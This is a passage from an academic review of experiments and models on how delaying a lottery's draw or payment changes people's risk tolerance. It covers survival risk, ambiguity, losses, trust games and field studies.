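**The probability–time trade-off.** Baucells and Heukamp (2012) treat waiting as equivalent to a lower chance of winning. They give a chance p of winning x after a delay t the weight w(p × exp(−r·t)), where the rate r is smaller for larger prizes. The model can explain higher risk tolerance for delayed outcomes even if r is constant. When a lottery and a sure amount are paid on the same date, delay reduces the sure amount's weight proportionally more than the lottery's, and a constant r gives exactly the survival-risk formula. Epper and Fehr-Duda object that the model needs r to depend on the prize because the lottery's weight falls with delay, but they consider only the lottery's weight.

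The models differ when the stakes vary. If r falls as the prize grows, the lottery's large prize loses less of its value from the wait than the smaller sure amount does, which further increases risk tolerance. The steeper discounting of small prizes in Paris is consistent with this assumption. The model covers only lotteries that pay a prize or nothing and are drawn on the payment date.

**Delay-dependent sensitivity.** Pan and colleagues' model, in which delay only straightens the weighting curve, describes the 2011 data well but doesn't explain the change. Its predictions differ from those of survival risk at small chances. In the example with s = 0.97, survival risk raises the observed weight on a 1/6 chance from 0.26 to 0.31, but in the 2011 experiment that weight fell. Epper and Fehr-Duda cite the experiment as support because the weights rose in the aggregate and for most participants,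 but a fall at 1/6 is incompatible with their model.

**Weaker feelings about distant risks.** People may fear a loss next year less than one today. Thomas Eisenbach and Martin Schmalz (2016) model this through the utility function, which should raise the value of every lottery and so can't explain lower values for small chances. In models by Larry Epstein and Igor Kopylov, people become more pessimistic as the payoff approaches, which would show up in the probability weights. Both approaches need to specify whether people fear the draw or the payoff. If they fear the draw, delaying only the draw should make them more risk tolerant, but *Temporal Risk Resolution* found more pessimism. If they fear the payoff, delaying it can raise risk tolerance even when the draw is immediate, as in Kemel and Paraschiv's results.

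**Psychological distance.** Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002) propose that people think about distant events more abstractly, so the size of a prize should matter more for a distant gamble and the odds of winning should matter less. Delay should then raise risk tolerance most for long shots with big prizes, and raise it little or even lower it for nearly certain wins. With delay, the 2011 participants became more responsive to the odds, which is evidence against this explanation, but the Warsaw students more than doubled their median value for a 5% chance, which fits the explanation.

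**Noisy or effortful valuation.** Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that people discount hyperbolically partly because delayed payments are hard to value. They found nearly the same pattern in tasks with similar calculations but no delay. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2022) derive falling discount rates from noisy predictions of future utility, though they don't study how risk and delay interact. If delay also makes lotteries harder to value, people's answers should drift toward the middle of the scale, which would lower the value they give to likely wins. But experimenters have found that people put more weight on large chances when outcomes are delayed.

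Chan and Toyoizumi (2025), in *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices*, also assume that a delayed reward can fail to arrive, but they replace the weighting curve with anticipated feelings about surprises. A person imagines how the uncertainty will unfold, with the expected payoff rising or falling at each step. A rise of z adds z^α to total surprise and a fall of z subtracts k·z^α. Both α and k are above 1, so large surprises count disproportionately and bad ones count more than good ones of the same size. Negative total surprise reduces the option's expected value. Waiting is unattractive because each period brings a small chance of a large disappointment.

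The model has two ways to represent a delayed lottery. The person can imagine the draw and the possible loss of the payment as separate events, or she can merge them by raising the chance of loss in every period. With the parameters that Chan and Toyoizumi use for illustration (k = 3, α = 1.6, four periods with a 3% chance of loss in each), and assuming that values scale with the amount, a 50% chance of €100 has these same-date certainty equivalents:

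| Lottery | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| Paid today | €38 |
| Delayed, separate events, late draw | €59 |
| Delayed, separate events, early draw | €55 |
| Delayed, merged events | €33 |

The version with separate events, unlike survival risk valued in stages, predicts higher risk tolerance even when the draw is immediate, so it is compatible with Kemel and Paraschiv's finding. Chan and Toyoizumi suggest that people merge the events when the task is demanding, such as naming a price, and keep them separate when they only have to choose. They use this to explain why some studies found that risk makes people more impatient and others found the reverse. But they already knew the studies' results when they classified the events in each as merged or separate, so new experiments that vary only the response method would be a better test.

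The model also explains why people usually dislike an uncertain payment date. Survival risk alone predicts that they should prefer one if they combine the chance of each date with the chance of being paid on it. With s = 0.8, a payment due in two periods arrives with probability 0.64, while one that is equally likely to come after one period or three arrives with probability 0.66. In Chan and Toyoizumi's model, learning that the payment will be late is a bad surprise, which can outweigh the slightly better chance of getting it. However, the model produces a strong dislike only if surprises about the date are given extra weight.

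### Results that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about long shots, likely wins and early draws. The table shows how a delay should change the value of a lottery relative to a sure amount on the same date:

| Explanation | 10% chance | 90% chance | Only the payment delayed, draw now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival risk, valued in stages | Higher | Higher | No change |
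| Survival risk, chances combined | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Probability–time trade-off | Higher | Higher | Not covered |
| Delay-dependent sensitivity | Lower | Higher | Not covered |
| Weaker feelings, through utility | Higher | Higher | Higher if people fear the payoff |
| Psychological distance | Higher | Little change or lower | Not specified |
| Noisy valuation | Higher | Lower | Not specified |
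| Anticipated surprise, separate events | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Noise and psychological distance explain the results least well for likely wins, where delay has usually raised the weights. Results for small chances would best distinguish delay-dependent sensitivity from survival risk, but those from the 2011 experiment and Kemel and Paraschiv's conflict. None of the explanations accounts for both results and for the pessimism about late draws. Several causes may act together, and Epper and Fehr-Duda themselves expect that utility, pure time preferences and reference points play some part.

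They consider changing people's doubts directly the ultimate test of their model. An experimenter could guarantee the delayed payment to a randomly chosen half of the participants, but this may have little effect. If the guarantee reduced the perceived risk of non-payment from 3% to 1%, the same-date value of a 50% chance in the example would fall only from €51 to €48, compared with €43 for an immediate lottery. Telling participants that there is a 20% chance that either payment will fail, with the failure settled together with the lottery, should raise the value to €62 even without a delay. If it did, and the participants whose values rose most also responded most to delay, this would support survival risk much more strongly than a fitted value of s can.

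## Losses, unknown probabilities and choices that involve other people

Most experiments on delayed lotteries ask students to choose among monetary gains with stated odds. Insurance, medical treatment and business investment also involve losses, unknown odds and decisions by other people. Each of these features changes what an experimenter has to measure, and may also change the effect of delay.

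### Losses

Suppose a participant faces a 50% chance of losing €100 and otherwise loses nothing. If her utility is linear and she gives the chance a weight of 0.45, the lottery is as bad for her as a sure loss of €45. She would pay at most €45 to avoid it, which is less than the average loss of €50, so she is risk seeking. If the weight rises to 0.52, she would pay up to €52, so she is risk averse. For gains, the same rise in the weight makes her more risk tolerant.

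An experimenter therefore needs a separate weighting curve for losses and can't assume that delay affects both curves in the same way. If delay makes people optimistic in general, it should lower the weights on losses and make people more tolerant of risky ones. Survival risk should make people less tolerant of risky losses when a lottery contains only losses. A debt due next year may never be collected, and because the weighting curve is steep near certainty, this doubt reduces the weight on a sure loss more than the weight on a risky one. With the curve from the survival-risk examples and a 3% chance that nobody collects, the sure loss that is as bad as a 50% chance of losing €100 rises from €43 to €51, so someone with that curve would pay more to avoid the gamble once it is delayed. Lotteries on losses could thus distinguish general optimism from survival risk, which have the same effect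 on choices about most gains.

Experiments on delayed losses are awkward to run with real money, because participants would have to come back months later to pay. The Polish experiment on the order of adjusting for delay and risk used hypothetical losses and valued them as amounts paid today, so it can't show whether delay changes the value of a risky loss when that value is an amount paid on the same date as the loss.

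In *Gain/Loss Asymmetry in Risky Intertemporal Choice*, Shelley (1994) studied lotteries that combine a gain with a loss. Shelley's 1991 working paper of the same title gives the details. Thirty MBA students in Texas rated 128 investments on a scale from the worst to the best in the set. Each investment had a 40% or 60% chance of gaining $60 to $1,000 and otherwise lost $160 to $900. The final payment came immediately or after 6, 12 or 24 months. The students rated the whole set twice, a day apart, and could then invest in a scaled-down version of one of the investments.

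With two outcomes of opposite sign, there are two discount factors to estimate. Shelley assumed that a rating depends on

w × D_g(t) × gain − (1 − w) × D_l(t) × loss,

where w is the weight on the chance of gaining, and D_g and D_l are the discount factors for gains and losses. If they are equal, delay shrinks both terms alike, and an investment that was worth taking stays worth taking. If D_l falls faster, the loss fades first and people accept more risk at a distance. A further version of the model added a one-time reduction for any delayed outcome, to represent doubt about whether it will happen. The average discount rates, in percent per year, were:

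| Delay | Gains | Losses | Gains, doubt separated | Losses, doubt separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.9 | 22.3 | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| 1 year | 6.0 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 years | 3.9 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Without the one-time reduction, the students discounted losses about twice as fast as gains, and the difference was significant at every delay. Separating out the doubt removed much of the difference, because the students apparently doubted future losses but not future gains. The remaining difference was significant only at the two-year delay.

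The effect on choices is modest. At the rates in the first two columns, a loss six months away counts for about 10% less than an immediate one, and a gain for about 5% less. Someone who needs a $200 prize to accept an even chance of losing $100 today would need about $189 if both outcomes were six months away, and about $187 if they were two years away. Nearly all the change happens in the first six months. Only seven of the 30 students discounted losses faster throughout, while one discounted gains faster and four treated the two differently at only one delay. For the other 18, the model with a single discount rate fitted about as well.

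In studies of sure payments, Richard Thaler (1981) and Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil (1989) found the opposite. People discounted receipts more steeply than payments, which would make a mixed lottery less attractive with delay. Shelley objects that their questions asked people to postpone or speed up money they already expected, and that this by itself changes the rates. Shelley's experiment avoids this problem because its investments had fixed dates, but its evidence for faster discounting of losses comes from only 30 people. The experiment also can't test what survival risk implies for losses alone, because it had no sure loss to compare with the lotteries.

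### Unknown probabilities

When nobody knows the odds, an experimenter has no stated probabilities from which to draw a weighting curve. Experimenters usually offer two lotteries with the same prize instead, one with known odds and one with unknown odds, and measure how much less people value the second. Economists call this gap ambiguity aversion. Delay can change the value of either lottery, so a study needs to measure the value of both at the earlier and the later date.

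Özgümüs, Rau and Trautmann (2024), in *Delayed risk in individual and social decisions*, varied the timing of lottery draws while keeping the payment date fixed. The 264 participants came to two meetings two weeks apart. Half learned the results of their lotteries at the first meeting and half at the second, and everyone received their winnings at the second. Özgümüs (2021), in *Five Essays on Experimental Economics*, reports an earlier version with full results.

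One box held 100 chips, ten in each of ten colors. A second box held 100 chips in an unknown mix of the same colors. Before they knew what the colors were for, participants picked eight that would win €10 in one pair of lotteries and two that would win €40 in the other. Someone with no reason to expect one color more than another should see the chances of winning as 80% and 20% with either box, so that all four lotteries pay €8 on average.

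Participants had €10 to spend and stated the most they would pay for each lottery. The computer drew a random price, and they bought the lottery only if the price was no higher than their bid. Because the bid decides whether they buy but not what they pay, the best strategy is to state one's true value. The average bids in the 2021 version were:

| Lottery | Known odds, draw now | Known odds, draw in 2 weeks | Unknown odds, draw now | Unknown odds, draw in 2 weeks |
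|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of €10 | €6.32 | €5.94 | €4.79 | €4.58 |
| 20% chance of €40 | €5.06 | €4.80 | €3.68 | €3.84 |

(The thesis prints €5.49 for the second figure in the top row, but the differences it reports fit only €5.94.)

For the 20% chance, the gap between bids for the lotteries with known and unknown odds shrank from €1.38 to €0.96 when the draw was late. The 2024 abstract describes this as less pronounced ambiguity aversion for low-probability lotteries. However, €0.26 of the €0.42 reduction came from lower bids for the lottery with known odds, and only €0.16 from higher bids for the one with unknown odds. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from a fall of about €1.00 to a rise of about €0.15, and the 2021 regressions showed no significant effect of delay on ambiguity aversion.

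The results were clearer for how much bids depended on the odds. With unknown odds, participants bid €1.11 more for the 80% chance than for the 20% chance when the draw was immediate, but only €0.74 more when it was late, a change that was significant in two of the three regressions. With known odds, the difference fell only from €1.26 to €1.14. Özgümüs, Rau and Trautmann were testing the psychological-distance account, in which people attend more to the prize and less to the odds when an event is remote. Their data support it mainly when the odds are unknown.

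Bids for both lotteries with known odds were 5–6% lower with the late draw. The differences are well within the margin of error, but they point in the same direction as the pessimism about late draws that Öncüler and colleagues found with matching probabilities. They don't measure the effect of delaying the payment, which raised risk tolerance in Kemel and Paraschiv's experiment. The €10 budget is another limitation. Anyone who valued the 20% chance of €40 at €12 could bid only €10, so the method may have understated how much people valued the long shots at both dates.

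Liu and Öncüler (2015), in *Ambiguity Attitudes Over Time*, found the reverse pattern. Delay reduced ambiguity aversion for likely events and left attitudes to unlikely ones unchanged, whether participants rated the lotteries or traded off probability against ambiguity. Liu and Öncüler suggest that people react emotionally to immediate lotteries and more analytically to future ones. Their experiment delayed payment as well as the draw, and Özgümüs points out that impatience could have affected the answers. However, impatience should affect both lotteries equally if a person compares two that pay on the same day. The two studies agree that delay may reduce ambiguity aversion, but they disagree about which probabilities this applies to.

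### Trust

In a trust game, the uncertainty comes from another person. A trustor decides how much money to send, the experimenter multiplies it, and a trustee decides how much to return. If the experimenter delays the trustee's decision, a trustor who sends less may have become less willing to take risks, or may only expect less back. The experimenter therefore also needs to ask trustors how much they expect back.

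The same 264 participants each had €6 and could send any part of it to a trustee in steps of €0.50. Özgümüs, Rau and Trautmann tripled the amount sent. Everyone decided as a trustor, and the computer then made half of them trustees. Trustees saw the amount at the first meeting, but those in the late group decided how much to return two weeks later.

| Average in the 2021 version | Trustee decides now | Trustee decides in 2 weeks | p-value |
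|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent | €4.26 | €4.04 | 0.33 |
| Expected return, averaged over sums of €1 to €6 | €4.78 | €4.31 | 0.04 |
| Amount returned | €5.89 | €4.44 | 0.05 |
| Return as a share of the amount sent | 127% | 92% | 0.02 |

The strongest effect is on the trustees, who faced no risk. After two weeks they returned a quarter less, and the average trustor went from making a profit to making a loss. Ten of the 66 trustees in the late group never came to the second meeting, so their decisions are missing. Özgümüs compares the drop with Grimm and Mengel's (2011) finding that a delay made people more willing to accept low offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.

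Trustors expected this but underestimated it. Their expectations work out at about 137% of the amount sent when the trustee decided at once and 123% when the decision was late, a fall of 14 percentage points. The actual fall was 35 points.

The 2024 abstract reports that delay lowers trust. In the 2021 version, the amount sent fell by only 5%, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 7%. Any fall came mostly from trustors expecting less back. In the regressions, trustors who expected €1 more back sent about €0.78 more, and controlling for expectations cut the estimated effect of delay from €0.61 to €0.19, neither of which was significant. Florian Ederer and Frédéric Schneider, who also delayed the trustee's decision, found no effect on how often people trusted.

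So the trust results don't contradict the finding that people are more risk tolerant about delayed lotteries. A delay doesn't change the odds of a die roll, but it may change the odds that a trustee will be generous, so it can change behavior even if risk attitudes stay the same. Studies of lotteries chosen on behalf of other people, such as the one by Cappelen and colleagues, avoid this complication because the odds don't depend on anyone's generosity.

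### People who are not students, and outcomes other than money

Nikolov's experiment in Tanzania is the clearest case of a delay effect outside a university. *Time Delay and Investment Decisions* (Nikolov 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that the participants were 36 years old on average, that most worked in informal farming, and that only about 18% had completed primary school. They had earned about $100 in the previous month, so the 2,000 shillings they divided came to just over 1% of a month's income. The result extends the pattern to a new population and to a different kind of delay, since Nikolov moved the date of investing and not the date of payment.

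In *Is diminishing impatience in time-dated risky prospects explained by probability weighting?*, Holden, Tilahun and Sommervoll (2022) also ran a field experiment, to test whether probability weighting could explain why people seem less impatient, per week of waiting, over longer horizons. Participants compared dated lotteries with dated sure amounts, over horizons from one week to two years.

A wrong assumption about probability weighting could in principle distort estimated discount rates. Suppose that a participant gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.45 and values the lottery in today's money, while the researcher assumes a weight of 0.50. The participant's valuation will then be 10% lower than the researcher expects at every date, and the researcher will attribute the gap to the delay. That gap implies an extra discount rate of about 5% a year over two years, but more than 500% a year over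 one week. The estimated discount rate would fall steeply with the horizon even if the participant's true rate were constant.

Holden and colleagues found strongly diminishing impatience, which did not shrink when they replaced the stated probabilities with weights from an estimated inverse-S curve. By contrast, Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin had linked falling discount rates to the shape of students' probability weighting curves. Both findings could still be right, because survival risk involves an unstated chance that the money never comes, and correcting the weights on the stated odds does not account for that chance.

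Health is harder to study than money because researchers can't reward participants with it. They could still ask people to choose between treatments with outcomes on the same date, such as one that will certainly leave a patient in moderate pain in ten years and one that will leave her with either no pain or a great deal. The answers would be hypothetical, and the utility curve would have to describe states of health instead of euros. The reference point may also move as the date approaches. Shelley recounts an observation about women who plan a birth without pain relief and then ask for it once labor begins. Before labor, pain is a future loss to weigh against the experience they want, but during labor it is their current state and relief has become a gain. Shelley also warns that people may discount deaths, disease or environmental damage differently from money. The monetary experiments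 therefore don't establish that patients become more risk tolerant when health outcomes are delayed.

### Horizons of many years

The largest gap in these studies is that none gives direct evidence of how people treat a real risk decades away. Idzikowska and colleagues tested delays of up to twelve months, and Shelley, like Holden and colleagues, went no further than two years. Questions about delays of 10 or 25 years, such as Weber and Chapman's, have used imaginary money.

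The existing results also don't show which way to extrapolate. If survival risk is the cause, the value of a 50% chance of €100 keeps rising, to €74 after ten years in the earlier example. If the effect instead levels off early, as Shelley's estimates for losses suggest, the ten-year value might still be close to the €50 reached after three months. The first value implies strong risk seeking and the second risk neutrality, but a three-month experiment can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

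Participants doubt distant payments most, which is a problem for longer experiments because doubt is one of the proposed causes. A researcher could remove most of the doubt about the payer by giving winners a ten-year government bond, but winners who could sell the bond the next week would not have to wait ten years.
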